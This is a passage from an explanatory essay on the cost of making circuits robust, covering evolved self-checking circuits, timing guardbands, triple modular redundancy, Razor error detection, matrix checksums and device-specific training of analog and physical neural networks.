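Garvie and Thompson made a much fairer comparison with conventional practice in *Low Overhead Self-Checking Combinational and Sequential Circuits Designed by Evolution*. Their circuits have an extra output that signals an error whenever a fault makes one of the other outputs wrong. The usual method is to build the circuit twice and compare the results, which more than doubles its size.

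Garvie and Thompson started each run from a conventional design and scored candidates in a digital simulation, first on the main task and then on detecting faults. The faults were single gates stuck at 0 or 1. They also varied the gate delays at random so that no circuit could rely on exact timing. The searches ran for several hours to several weeks on around 200 computers contributed by volunteers.

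All eight benchmark circuits evolved to detect every such fault in the main logic that affected its behaviour. On average, the self-checking versions were 66.9% larger than the unprotected circuits. They added 42.0% of the hardware that duplication and comparison would add. The best earlier designs added 73.2%, and some of those detected fewer than 95% of faults. Garvie and Thompson also cite earlier work in which self-checking two-bit multipliers needed about half the extra hardware of duplication.

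In one of the smallest examples, the evolved circuit feeds some of its outputs into the XOR gates that produce others. An XOR gate's output flips if either input flips, so an error in one output travels along the chain and changes the last. A few extra gates therefore need to check only the last output. The main logic also shrank from six gates to five. Engineers normally keep the working circuit separate from the checking circuit, but here some gates serve both purposes.

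In a second set of runs, Garvie and Thompson let evolution add to the original circuit but not change it. The additions then averaged 56.1% of the overhead of duplication, up from 42.0%. Circuits from both sets detect the same faults, so the increase comes from the ban on changing the original circuit.

The largest benchmark, a decoder with 5 inputs and 16 outputs, is a good worked example. The last row is an estimate that assumes four two-input gates per voter.

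| Version of the decoder | Total gates | Added gates | Effect of one harmful fault in the main logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 26 | 0 | Wrong output without warning |
| Evolved self-checking | 43 | 17 | Wrong output with warning |
| Duplicated and compared | 83 | 57 | Wrong output with warning |
| Triplicated with voting | 142 | 116 | Correct output |

Suppose again that each gate fails with the same small probability p, and that any fault in the unprotected decoder matters. The decoder has 26 gates, so its chance of failing without warning is 26p. The evolved version and duplication both reduce this almost to zero, but a fault can still disable the warning signal itself. The evolved version adds 17 gates, or 0.65 for each original gate, while duplication adds 2.2 for each original gate. The evolved version would also need fewer repairs, because it has 43 gates that can fail, compared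 with 83 in the duplicated version.

But only the triplicated decoder is robust to these faults, because it keeps working when they occur instead of just detecting them. Detection is enough if the equipment can stop safely or switch to a spare. An aircraft's control system may have to keep running, and in that case the 17 gates cannot replace the 116.

### Analog filters that survive damage

Making an analog circuit robust can reduce its performance instead of requiring more parts. *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits* describes evolving low-pass filters, which let low frequencies through and block high ones. The experimenters simulated damage by adding a resistor, either across a component to imitate a partial short circuit or in line with it to imitate a partial disconnection. They measured each filter's performance over a range of damage levels, damaging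 whichever component would hurt performance most.

Filters evolved with and without selection for robustness both ended up with 9 or 10 components. The experimenters conclude that robustness need not make a circuit much more complex. However, their method limited the size of every circuit and merged components that did the same job, so the robust filters had little room to grow. The two kinds of filter also performed differently, as the table shows with averages over five runs. The peak score is presumably the one without damage, and the robustness score is the sum of the worst-case scores at 101 levels of damage.

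| Type of damage | Levels of damage used in selection | Peak score | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | None | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Short circuit | Zero and maximum | 0.18 | 3.11 |
| Disconnection | None | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Disconnection | Two intermediate levels | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Disconnection | Zero and maximum | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Each individual score is 1 divided by the filter's total weighted error, so inverting the score gives the error. For short circuits, selection for robustness raised the error without damage from about 3.3 to 5.6, an increase of two-thirds, but cut the typical error with damage by about half, from roughly 62 to 32. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often components fail. A filter that is undamaged nearly all the time would usually be better without selection for robustness.

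How much performance filters lose when they evolve to tolerate disconnection can depend on the levels of damage used to test them. When the experimenters scored filters at two intermediate levels of damage, the peak score fell from 0.30 to 0.02. When they instead scored filters with no damage and with the maximum damage, robustness was almost the same and the peak score was higher than in ordinary evolution. Filters could therefore survive damage without the drop in peak score. Those scored at the intermediate levels had never been tested undamaged, so selection did nothing to preserve how well they worked in that state.

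Selection for robustness took two to three times as many simulations, but it helped the filters behave much as predicted when built from real components, whose values differ slightly from the ideal ones in the simulation. The same project evolved deliberately fragile filters, meant to reveal tampering, and their performance changed as soon as standard components replaced the ideal ones. The design most fragile to short circuits had very few components, so it had no others to compensate for a damaged one.

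### Speed, power and variation in logic cells

Most of these experiments measure size but not speed or power, although engineers can often trade one for another. James Hilder and colleagues at the University of York studied this trade-off in standard cells, the small ready-made gates from which designers assemble most chips. They kept each cell's layout and evolved the dimensions of its transistors, using simulations that included the random differences between transistors on a real chip.

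By a standard rule, the random variation in a transistor's switching voltage is inversely proportional to the square root of its area, so halving the variation takes four times the area. But larger transistors have more capacitance, so they take more energy to switch and slow down the gates that drive them. No single size is best, so the York group used an algorithm that optimizes for several objectives at once and keeps any design that no other design beats on every measure.

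The result is a range of designs rather than a single best one. An engineer can compare designs of equal speed to see how much extra power a given reduction in variation requires. The filter experiments don't allow this comparison, because the robust filters differed from the ordinary ones in both robustness and performance when undamaged.

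## What robustness costs in conventional chips

Larger transistors are only one way to deal with the variation the York group studied. Manufacturers also run their chips more slowly, or at a higher voltage, than most of them need. So even a circuit that follows every digital rule sacrifices some performance to work everywhere. Engineers have measured this loss much more thoroughly than the savings from evolved circuits.

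### Guardbands

In a clocked circuit, every signal has to reach the next memory element before the next clock tick. The delay of the slowest route, called the critical path, sets the fastest safe clock speed. That delay varies with the chip, its supply voltage and its temperature, all of which were on Thompson's list of operating conditions. The voltage drops when much of the chip starts working at once. At low voltage, heat can speed gates up instead of slowing them. The delay also grows over years of use as the transistors age.

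Bull, Das and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction* that these changes happen at very different speeds. Ageing takes most of a chip's life, a hot spot develops in around a millisecond, and the voltage can drop within a few clock cycles. A sensor can track the slow changes but may react too late to the fast ones.

A conventional guardband covers all of them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical path takes 0.8 nanoseconds on a typical chip in normal conditions. The designer allows 10% for slow transistors, 8% for voltage drops, 5% for heat and 5% for ageing. These allowances multiply, so the clock period has to be

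0.8 × 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.05 nanoseconds.

The clock then runs at about 954 MHz instead of 1,250 MHz. A new, typical chip in a cool room therefore runs 24% slower than it could, because the clock speed is set to allow for problems that this chip doesn't have.

Real guardbands can be larger than this. Bull and colleagues built a processor that standard timing analysis rated at 724 MHz. The analysis assumed slow transistors, a temperature of 125 °C and a supply of 0.9 volts instead of the usual 1 volt. One typical chip, running an ordinary program at 1 volt, made no timing errors until it reached 1.1 GHz, about 50% faster.

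Rowlings, Tyrrell and Trefzer (2021), in *Operating Beyond FPGA Tool Limitations*, found an even wider gap on an FPGA. They tested a 32-bit multiplier at eight positions on one chip. The design software rated them at 50 to 53 MHz, but the first errors appeared at 98 to 103 MHz. At 125 °C, which is 40 degrees above the chip's rated limit, the first errors appeared at 93 to 100 MHz.

Guardband explains only part of that gap. Rowlings and colleagues suspect that their chip was a faster model sold under a slower rating, which might account for about 20%. They also ran one multiplier at a time with empty cells around it, whereas the software has to allow for the whole chip being busy. Each test tried a million random pairs of numbers out of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, so it could easily have missed the slowest ones. The multipliers probably had a lot of spare speed, but these results don't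 show that FPGAs in general can safely run at twice their rating.

### The cost in power and area

Instead of slowing the clock, a manufacturer can raise the voltage until the slowest chips keep up. The power that a chip uses to switch its gates, called dynamic power, is approximately

P = αCV²f,

where C is the capacitance of the gates and wires, α is the fraction of it that switches in each cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. At a fixed frequency, 10% more voltage multiplies the power by 1.1² = 1.21, so it costs 21% more power. Leakage, the current that flows even when nothing switches, increases as well.

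In *Predictive Guardbanding* (2019), Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues found a voltage guardband of about 20% on several commercial graphics cards. Dynamic power scales with the square of voltage, so a card that ran at 80% of its normal voltage would use 36% less. But the lowest safe voltage changes with the program, so a manufacturer that doesn't know what its customers will run has to allow for the most demanding one. Leng and colleagues propose using software to predict the lowest safe voltage.

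A guardband also makes the chip larger. If the design software must assume slow transistors, it uses bigger gates and adds extra ones to meet the same timing requirement. To estimate this increase in size, Jeong, Kahng and Samadi (2009), in *Impact of Guardband Reduction On Design Outcomes*, narrowed the assumed gap between the best-case and worst-case delay of every gate, then had commercial design software lay out the same circuits again for the same clock speed.

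| Circuits | Cut in guardband | Fall in area | Fall in dynamic power | Fall in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and image compression (90 and 65 nm technology) | 40% | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| Embedded processor (45 nm) | 30% | 8% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are fairly rough and come from design software, not measurements of finished chips. For the first row, Jeong and colleagues elsewhere give higher averages of about 18%, 20% and 29%. They also cite earlier work in which trivial changes, such as renaming the inputs, altered the software's results by up to 12%. That is almost as large as the fall in area, but noise alone probably wouldn't make the area shrink steadily as the guardband shrinks.

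If the figures are about right, cutting the guardband by 40% saves roughly as much area as evolution saved on the four-bit multiplier, and does so for whole circuits of tens of thousands of gates.

A smaller guardband means that more chips fail, unless the factory also makes its transistors more uniform. Jeong and colleagues assume that the full guardband extends three standard deviations either side of the average, which covers 99.73% of chips. After a 40% cut, it extends only 1.8 standard deviations and covers about 93%. But a smaller guardband also makes each chip smaller, so more fit on a silicon wafer and each is less likely to contain a defect. In their model, shrinking the guardband by about a quarter raises the number of good chips per wafer by up to 4%, even though more chips fall outside the guardband. Cutting it by more than about 40% reduces the number of good chips below its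 original level.

### Adjusting the margin while the chip runs

A fixed guardband wastes power because it always protects against the worst conditions, which rarely occur. *Active Management of Timing Guardband to Save Energy in POWER7*, by Lefurgy, Drake and colleagues, describes an IBM server from 2011 that measures its timing margin and adjusts its voltage to match.

Each of the processor's eight cores contains five monitors. On every clock tick, a monitor sends a pulse along a chain of gates and wires that imitates a critical path, and it records how far the pulse gets before the next tick. If the voltage drops, the pulse doesn't get as far, and the clock slows by up to 7% within about five nanoseconds to give the real signals more time to arrive.

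A slower controller uses any spare timing margin to save power. Every 32 milliseconds, it compares the average clock speed with the target. It lowers the voltage by 6.25 millivolts if the clock is faster than the target and raises it by the same amount if the clock is slower.

When Lefurgy and colleagues cut the guardband as far as they could, the processors and their memory buffers used 24% less power on a standard set of programs, with no loss of performance. Keeping half the guardband still saved 20%. The two results are close partly because the monitors can only be set in coarse steps. The monitors and the changes to the clock take up 0.2% of a core's area.

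The adjustable clock also made the processor more robust. Without it, a chip failed when the voltage was 206 millivolts below normal, but with it the chip still gave correct results at 312 millivolts below normal, though more slowly. The adaptive processor uses less power than the conventional one in normal conditions, but it doesn't guarantee a speed at every instant. A web server can usually do without that guarantee, but a motor controller might need it.

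However, this was a prototype tested in a room at 22 to 24 °C. A commercial version would also need some margin for ageing and for errors in the monitors, so Lefurgy and colleagues consider the half-guardband setting more realistic.

Recent savings are similar. Semiconductor Engineering's *IBM’s Tellum II Voltage Guard Band Reduction*, which summarises papers that IBM presented in 2025, reports 18% less power for the Telum II chip and 10% less for the whole system. When the chip's sensors detect a voltage drop, a core issues fewer instructions until the voltage recovers, which slows the processor by less than 0.5% on average. If an error occurs anyway, a recovery unit in the core handles it, and the controller starts slowing the core sooner in future.

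### Three copies and a vote

A guardband doesn't protect against a broken gate or a stored bit flipped by radiation. Engineers who need that protection, for example in spacecraft, can use triple modular redundancy, which takes a majority vote among three copies of a circuit, as in the estimate for the two-bit multiplier.

Suppose that each copy works with probability R, that the copies fail independently, and that the voter is perfect. The system works if all three copies work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives

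R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99, this is 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997. The chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%, a factor of 34.

Triple modular redundancy, which runs three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote on each output, needs more than three times the area and about three times the power of a single copy. The overhead is even larger for small circuits with many outputs, such as Garvie and Thompson's decoder, because each output needs its own voter. Each voter also delays the signals that pass through it.

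Triplication also helps much less if any of the assumptions is wrong. A voter that works only 99.9% of the time raises the chance of failure from 0.03% to 0.13%. The chance rises about as much if a tenth of each copy's failures have a shared cause that disables all three, since those failures alone contribute 0.1%. Heat is one such cause. Three copies of Thompson's tone discriminator on one warm chip would tend to misclassify the same tones, and a majority vote would not correct those errors.

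Time matters too. If each copy breaks down at a constant rate λ and nobody repairs it, then R = e^(−λt) after a time t. The average life of a single copy is 1/λ. The average life of the triplicated system is the area under its reliability curve,

3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ),

which is a sixth shorter. Triplication is better for a mission that is short compared with the life of a part, and worse once each copy is more likely than not to have failed. On an FPGA, radiation can also flip a configuration bit, which changes the circuit until something reloads the correct bit. Regular reloading matters because two damaged copies can outvote the good one.

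Designers can also harden the transistors and memory cells themselves. The RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of the PowerPC 750 processor, gives a rough idea of the effect on speed and area. According to the two chips' published specifications, it runs at up to 200 MHz on a die of about 130 square millimetres, while the commercial version reached 366 MHz on 67 square millimetres. Hardening therefore seems to go with almost double the area and a little over half the speed, though some of the difference comes from the chips' different manufacturing processes. A commercial chip also might not have survived the same missions.

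### Circuits in which every gate can fail

A triplicated circuit can still fail if its voter fails, and adding voters to check that voter only moves the problem to them. The mathematician John von Neumann (1956) studied what circuits can do when every gate gives the wrong output with a small probability ε, independently of the others.

Von Neumann's method carries each signal on a bundle of wires and repeatedly takes majority votes among them. Suppose that each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with probability p, independently. Without noise in the voter, the majority would be wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The voter's own errors change this to

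p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If each voting gate fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%) and its inputs are wrong 5% of the time, its output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Another round of voting reduces this to 1.1%, and further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%. The error rate can't fall below 1%, because the last gate fails that often by itself. If ε is 1/6 or more, the errors grow with each round until the signal carries no information.

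So a circuit can be about as reliable as its last gate if ε is small enough. Three results describe how many extra gates this takes:

- Building on von Neumann's method, later mathematicians proved that any function that needs n perfect gates needs at most about n log n noisy ones, up to a constant factor.
- Nicholas Pippenger (1985) showed that for almost all functions a constant factor is enough, so the cost doesn't grow with n.
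- Péter Gács and Anna Gál (1994) proved that some functions can't avoid the logarithm. If a function has sensitivity s, it needs at least about s log s noisy gates.

A circuit's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that each change the answer when flipped alone. A parity circuit computes whether the number of 1s among its inputs is odd, so flipping any input changes the answer, which gives it the maximum sensitivity. A parity circuit with n inputs needs n − 1 two-input gates if the gates are perfect, but at least about n log n if they are noisy.

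A simplified argument shows where the logarithm comes from. If an input feeds k gates, the chance that all k fail and the input is lost is roughly εᵏ. With s sensitive inputs, the chance of losing at least one is about sεᵏ. k has to grow in proportion to log s to keep this chance small. For a million inputs and ε = 1%, k has to be 4 to keep it to 1%.

The lower bound is the closest thing to a proof that robust circuits must be larger, but it depends heavily on the model of failure. It applies when gates fail at random and independently each time they are used, and it compares them with perfect gates, which aren't available. It also leaves out the constant factor, so it can't give the size of a particular chip. Most importantly for evolved circuits, a change of chip or temperature affects many gates in the same way for a long time. Neither von Neumann's construction nor the lower bound covers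 that case, so the theorems don't show that a circuit must be larger to work on every chip.

### Catching late signals

Redundancy is also a poor way to recover the power lost to a guardband. Suppose lowering the voltage saves 36% of a circuit's power but causes occasional errors. Comparing the outputs of two copies at the lower voltage could reveal the errors, but together the copies would use 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times the original power.

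Razor is a much cheaper method, because it duplicates only the moment at which a signal is read. Das, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, built it into a 64-bit processor. In its original form, it works like this:

1. When the clock ticks, a memory element stores the signal at the end of a critical path and passes it to the next stage.
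2. A fraction of a cycle later, a second memory element samples the same wire. The designers limit how far the voltage can fall, so that even the slowest signal has arrived by then.
3. A gate compares the two samples. If they match, the processor carries on.
4. If they differ, the signal was late. The processor cancels any work that used the wrong value and repeats it with the right one.
5. A controller counts the errors. It lowers the voltage when there are almost none and raises it when there are too many.

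Signals can also arrive too early. If the next signal on a short path arrives before the second sample is taken, the processor reports an error that didn't happen. Designers prevent this by adding gates that slow the short paths.

Bull and colleagues used a later version of Razor, in which a detector checks for changes on the wire around the clock tick. After an error, the processor discards all unfinished instructions and repeats them at half speed so that the same instruction doesn't fail again. Only signals that might be late need a detector, so detectors were added to 503 of the processor's 2,976 registers and a few dozen other points. In total, Razor added 6.9% to the area and, in simulation, 9.4% to the power.

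They tested 87 chips, including batches with fast and slow transistors. Without Razor, all of them would need 1.2 volts to run at 1 GHz, because the slowest chip needs 1.17 volts for the most demanding program and some margin on top. With Razor, each chip could settle at its own voltage. For an ordinary program, this was 1.07 volts for the slow chip, 0.96 for a typical one and 0.92 for a fast one. The saving depends a lot on the comparison:

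| Comparison at 1 GHz | Without Razor | With Razor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest power among the 87 chips, at a fixed 1.2 volts without Razor | 100 mW | 48 mW | 52% |
| One typical chip, at a fixed 1.2 volts without Razor | 71 mW | 40.5 mW | 43% |
| The same chip, if ideal sensors had already adjusted its voltage | 58.7 mW | 40.5 mW | about 30% |

The last row is a better guide to what error correction adds than the 52% saving Bull and colleagues emphasise, because sensors alone can remove much of the guardband. All of the chips contained the Razor circuits, even in the comparison without Razor. If those circuits used their normal power throughout, a processor built without them would have used about 91 mW instead of 100, and the 52% saving would be 47%.

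### When Razor doesn't pay

Repeating work takes time and energy, so the error rate has to stay low. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the probability of a fault,

P ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min)),

where V_min is the minimum voltage for reliable operation and β sets how steeply errors increase near it. Each equal drop in voltage therefore multiplies the errors by the same factor, while the power saved by each drop stays about the same.

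In an example with invented numbers, each 10-millivolt drop in voltage multiplies the error rate by ten, and each error requires ten extra instructions. Lowering the voltage from 0.90 to 0.89 volts saves about 2% of the dynamic power. If this raises the error rate from 0.01% to 0.1% of instructions, the extra work rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the step is worth taking. The next step saves another 2% but raises the extra work to 10%. The best voltage is therefore close to the point where errors first appear.

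A well-optimised processor can make this edge sharper, because designers often balance its stages to take about the same time, so many paths start to fail together. On the typical chip, four detectors reported errors at 1.1 GHz and 122 did at 1.2 GHz. The processor still gave correct answers up to 1.6 GHz, but it spent so much time repeating instructions that its useful speed fell sharply. At 1.1 GHz, a program designed to stress the chip triggered 249 detectors instead of four, so no fixed setting is best for every program.

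In *Elastic Timing Scheme for Energy-Efficient and Robust Performance*, Samanta, Venkataraman and colleagues regard Razor as a poor choice for real-time systems and for circuits with feedback loops, because correcting an error stalls the processor or makes it discard work. They propose briefly speeding up the circuit after an error instead. A processor that repeats work to correct errors must also keep its results provisional until the check is complete, because it can't take back a command it has already sent, for example to a motor. Bull and colleagues added two stages to their processor for this purpose.

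Design effort may be the biggest obstacle. Razor changes the critical paths, whereas IBM's monitors sit beside them and leave the rest of the design unchanged. Lefurgy and colleagues acknowledge that Razor can remove more of the guardband because it can recover when the voltage goes too low, but they expect it to take more work to design and verify. Rinkinen, Safarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, note that few commercially successful chips detect timing errors the way Razor does, probably because of the design cost.

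### Checking the answer instead of the circuit

For some calculations, a program can check the answer without any special circuits. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. Suppose that C = AB, where

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of A add up to (4, 6). Multiplying this row by B gives (62, 72), which matches the column totals of C. If a late signal changes one entry of C, one of the totals no longer matches. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications and the check takes n² more, so it adds a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow.

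Rinkinen and colleagues applied this check to the calculations that a radio base station uses to separate signals from many users. They ran the matrix multiplications on an FPGA and lowered its voltage from the normal 1 volt until the check first detected an error, at 0.807 volts. Power fell from 119 to 76 milliwatts, or by 36%, close to the 35% that the V² formula gives. The checks typically added about 3% to the running time, so the energy per task was around 0.64 × 1.03 = 0.66 of the original, a saving of about 34%.

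That figure covers only the matrix unit, not the processor that ran the rest of the program. The safe region also ended abruptly. At 0.8 volts, 7 millivolts lower, the share of wrong bits in the received data jumped from 4%, which was due to radio noise, to almost 70%. Near the edge, the check missed some very small errors, but these didn't affect the received data.

Slowing the clock allowed even lower voltages, but did not always reduce the energy used per cycle. This energy, calculated by dividing the power by the clock frequency, was 1.19 nanojoules at the normal voltage and 100 MHz. At the lowest error-free voltage for each speed, it was 0.76 nanojoules at 100 MHz, 0.64 at 50 MHz and 0.72 at 25 MHz.

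Memory is easier to check than calculation because the correct output is whatever was stored. *VolTune* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the error-correcting codes built into an FPGA's memory corrected over 90% of the faults caused by low voltage. These codes store a few extra bits with each word, which takes far less memory than storing three copies.

Some designs save power by tolerating small errors. In *GAVINA* (2025), a circuit for neural networks uses a safe voltage for the most significant bits of a calculation, where errors change the result most, and a lower voltage for the rest. *ReaLM* (2025) combines low voltage with checksums for language models and reports energy savings of up to about 36% in the parts of a model that tolerate errors best, with smaller savings in more sensitive parts. In both cases, part of the savings comes from accepting less exact results, so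 they aren't directly comparable with those of a processor that has to get every bit right.

The savings from Razor and from checksums are unreliable gains in the sense of the objection to evolved circuits. They depend on the particular chip, its temperature and even the program it is running, and without a check they would be useless. A simple inequality shows when a check makes them usable. Let the cost of a task with the full guardband be 1. Running without the guardband saves s, checking the answer costs c, and a fraction e of tasks have to be repeated with the full guardband at a cost of 1 each. The total is

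1 − s + c + e,

so the method pays when s > c + e. The check must also catch nearly every error that matters, since the formula counts only the errors that somebody notices.

For large matrices, c is small because checking a product is much easier than computing it. It isn't small for the tone discriminator, because a circuit that could check the discriminator's answers would have to tell the two tones apart itself, and could then replace it. Testing the discriminator occasionally with a known tone would be simpler, but would reveal drift only after the discriminator might already have made mistakes.

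## Analog and physical computers trained for one device

Guardbands, voting and error checks all help meet the requirement that every chip of a given type give the same answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2022 that computers that learn could drop this requirement. He called the alternative "mortal computation", in which the learned values are useful only on one particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

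A summary of the argument appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People designed digital computers to do exactly what they are told, on any copy of the machine. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.
2. A computer that learns doesn't need exact instructions. It can adjust itself until its outputs are right, whatever its components happen to do.
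3. Its hardware can therefore be analog, use very little power and vary from one machine to the next.
4. This only works with a learning method that doesn't need an accurate model of the hardware.

The energy saving comes from using physical effects to do the arithmetic. The four-bit multipliers that Vassilev and colleagues evolved took 57 gates, whereas a single cell in an analog memory chip can multiply. The cell stores a weight as its conductance (how easily current flows through it), and the current is the conductance times the input voltage. Currents from cells on the same wire add up, so two cells with conductances 2 and 3 and inputs of 1 and 2 volts give a total current of 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 units. Keeping the weights in place also saves energy, because moving them between memory and processor can take more energy than the arithmetic.

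The obvious drawback is that what a device has learned is lost with it, unless another device can learn to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this teaching slow and painful. Digital copies of a model can instead train on different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, so he argues for mortal computers on the basis of energy use and doesn't claim they would be better overall.

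*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) makes the stronger claim that hardware can only become more efficient by using its natural physics, and that doing so unavoidably ties each network to one device. This applies the argument against robustness to learned weights instead of evolved circuits. It has the same weakness, because an analog effect can still be much the same on every chip.

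Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that an idealised analog computer working with infinitely precise numbers could solve problems that no digital computer can, but that it loses this advantage once it has to tolerate arbitrarily small disturbances. Robustness removes the whole gain in this case, but no physical device could have provided that gain anyway. The remaining potential gains are speed and lower energy use.

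### Searching for voltages on a material

The most extreme version of training for one device starts with a material that nobody designed as a circuit. Miller and Downing named this approach "evolution in materio" in 2002, according to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017). The search works much like Thompson's evolution of circuits on an FPGA, but it changes voltages applied to the material instead of configuration bits. A search like this produced the liquid crystal tone discriminator in *Evolution in Materio*.

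The material produces its output almost instantly once the search is finished, but the search can take a long time, so some experimenters search in simulation first. *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023) did this for a computer made of shallow water and left the "reality gap", the difference between simulated and real water, for later work.

A recent experiment suggests that trained settings can be specific to one device. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) describes small nonlinear devices with several electrodes, where the choice of electrode for each input affects the result. The experimenters trained each variation 100 times on simple tasks, such as separating two crescent-shaped groups of points. They assigned inputs to electrodes at random in half of the runs and let training choose in the other half.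 The best assignments differed from device to device. With one or two devices, random assignment sometimes found the best configuration, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as devices are added.

### Physics-aware training

Blind search becomes slow when a system has thousands of settings. Researchers normally avoid this in neural networks by using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. That calculation needs a formula for the whole system, and nobody has an exact formula for a physical device.

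*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced a compromise called physics-aware training. The real device processes the input, so the error reflects the device's actual behavior. A digital model of the device then estimates which way to change each setting.

In an example with invented numbers, a device has one setting, θ, and should output 9. The model predicts an output of 2θ, but the real device gives 1.8θ. Training on the model alone would stop at θ = 4.5, where the device gives 8.1. Physics-aware training measures this output, which is 0.9 too low, and uses the model's slope of 2 to determine that θ should go up. The slope is slightly wrong but has the right sign, so repeated small steps reach θ = 5, where the device gives 9. A second device that gives 2.1θ would output 10.5 at this setting and 9.45 at the uncorrected one, so correcting for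 the first device's error makes the second device less accurate.

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the model only has to be approximately right, but that training may be slow if the device's settings change slowly. The method can also fail if the model is poor. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024), Xu, Luo and colleagues simulated an optical network with large manufacturing errors. Physics-aware training reached only 67.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. A version that also learned to correct its model reached 92.3% but took more than three times as long to train.

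Equilibrium propagation needs no separate model of the device, which makes it closer to what Hinton had in mind. As Ulmann and colleagues describe it, the circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across it in the two states. The method needs no backward error signal, and the circuit can estimate the gradient reliably even with irregular components.

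### Moving what was learned to another device

In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well learned weights transfer between real devices. They used memristors, components whose resistance depends on the signals they have recently received, as reservoirs for recognising spoken digits. When they trained the layer that reads the reservoir on one niobium-oxide device and used it with another, it was 13.8% accurate, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. A layer trained on the second device was 88% accurate.

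Zhang and colleagues then trained a single layer on signals from several devices and tested it on a device not used in training. It scored 89.4%, so making the layer portable did not lower its score in this test. The approach resembles Thompson's use of five FPGAs to evolve a robust tone discriminator. Zhang and colleagues' standard procedure needs no extra data because it divides the same training signal among the devices.

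Their result for titanium-oxide memristors is less clear-cut. Each reservoir used a set of three devices. Three layers, each trained on a different set, scored 28.2%, 67.8% and 81.8% on a fourth set, and training on all three sets together raised the score to 92.4%. However, the fourth set was only partly new, because it shared two of its three devices, in the same positions, with one of the training sets. The gains were also largest when the new devices fell within the range of variation in the training devices, so a batch with unusual characteristics might do worse.

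Training can also aim for robustness without using several devices. Xu and colleagues' method minimises the error plus a penalty for how steeply the error rises when the settings change. The penalty favours settings around which the error stays low, so that a device with slightly different components still performs nearly as well.

They tested this on a real optical chip whose microscopic rings act as weights. Their model treated the rings as identical, although measurements showed that they differed. Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy in theory and 80% on the chip, while the robust version scored 97% on the chip. With the chip between 21 and 23 °C, the ordinary version's accuracy fell as low as 7%, but the robust version remained accurate. In a 20 °C room without temperature control, the robust version scored 91% and the ordinary one 52%. The experiment is weak evidence about large chips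 because it used only four rings.

In simulations of the larger optical network, the version trained on one device with a self-correcting model scored 92.3% on that device but 58.6% on devices with different errors. Physics-aware training with the added penalty scored 96.1% on its own device and 95.2% on others. This robust version did better even on the training device, probably because the penalty made the search less sensitive to errors in the model. A perfect search for one device could still do better on that device than either version.

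*LCAP* (2026) divides the loss into a part shared by all chips and a part specific to each. Weights for an ideal optical network averaged 80.4% on 30 chips and scored 60.2% on the worst. One correction shared by all the chips raised the average to 92.7% and the worst score to 89.2%. Adapting to each chip, using its responses to 32 test inputs, raised them to 93.4% and 90.5%. About 95% of the improvement in the average therefore came from the shared correction. Individual training might recover more than this quick adaptation, which took far less work than the seven hours of further evolution that Thompson's circuit needed in a new region.

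Analog weights can sometimes work on more than one device if the system is designed for portability from the start. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) reports running the same trained parameters, without retraining, on an optical crystal module and an electronic radio-frequency mixer, which work by quite different physics.

### One set of weights for every chip

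Noise-aware training applies the same idea to analog memory chips. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, used it to adapt language models. Their method has five steps:

1. The original model generates 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.
2. A copy of the model processes this text with small random errors added to its weights. The software also rounds the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits, to imitate the converters between the digital and analog parts of a chip.
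3. The software compares the copy's outputs with the original's and adjusts the copy's noise-free weights to bring them closer.
4. After each adjustment, it clips the largest weights to a set limit.
5. The final weights go onto any chip of that kind.

The errors in step 2 follow the formula

w′ = w + γmτ,

where w is the intended weight, m is the size of the largest weight in the same channel (a group of weights that feed one output), τ is a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and γ sets the amount of noise. Values of γ between 0.02 and 0.03 worked best. If the largest weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, the typical error is 0.01. That changes a weight of 0.4 by 2.5%, but a weight of 0.02 by half. Clipping the largest weight to 0.25 halves the error for every weight in the channel. Büchel and colleagues found that clipping contributed more to robustness than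 noise did, and that the combination was best.

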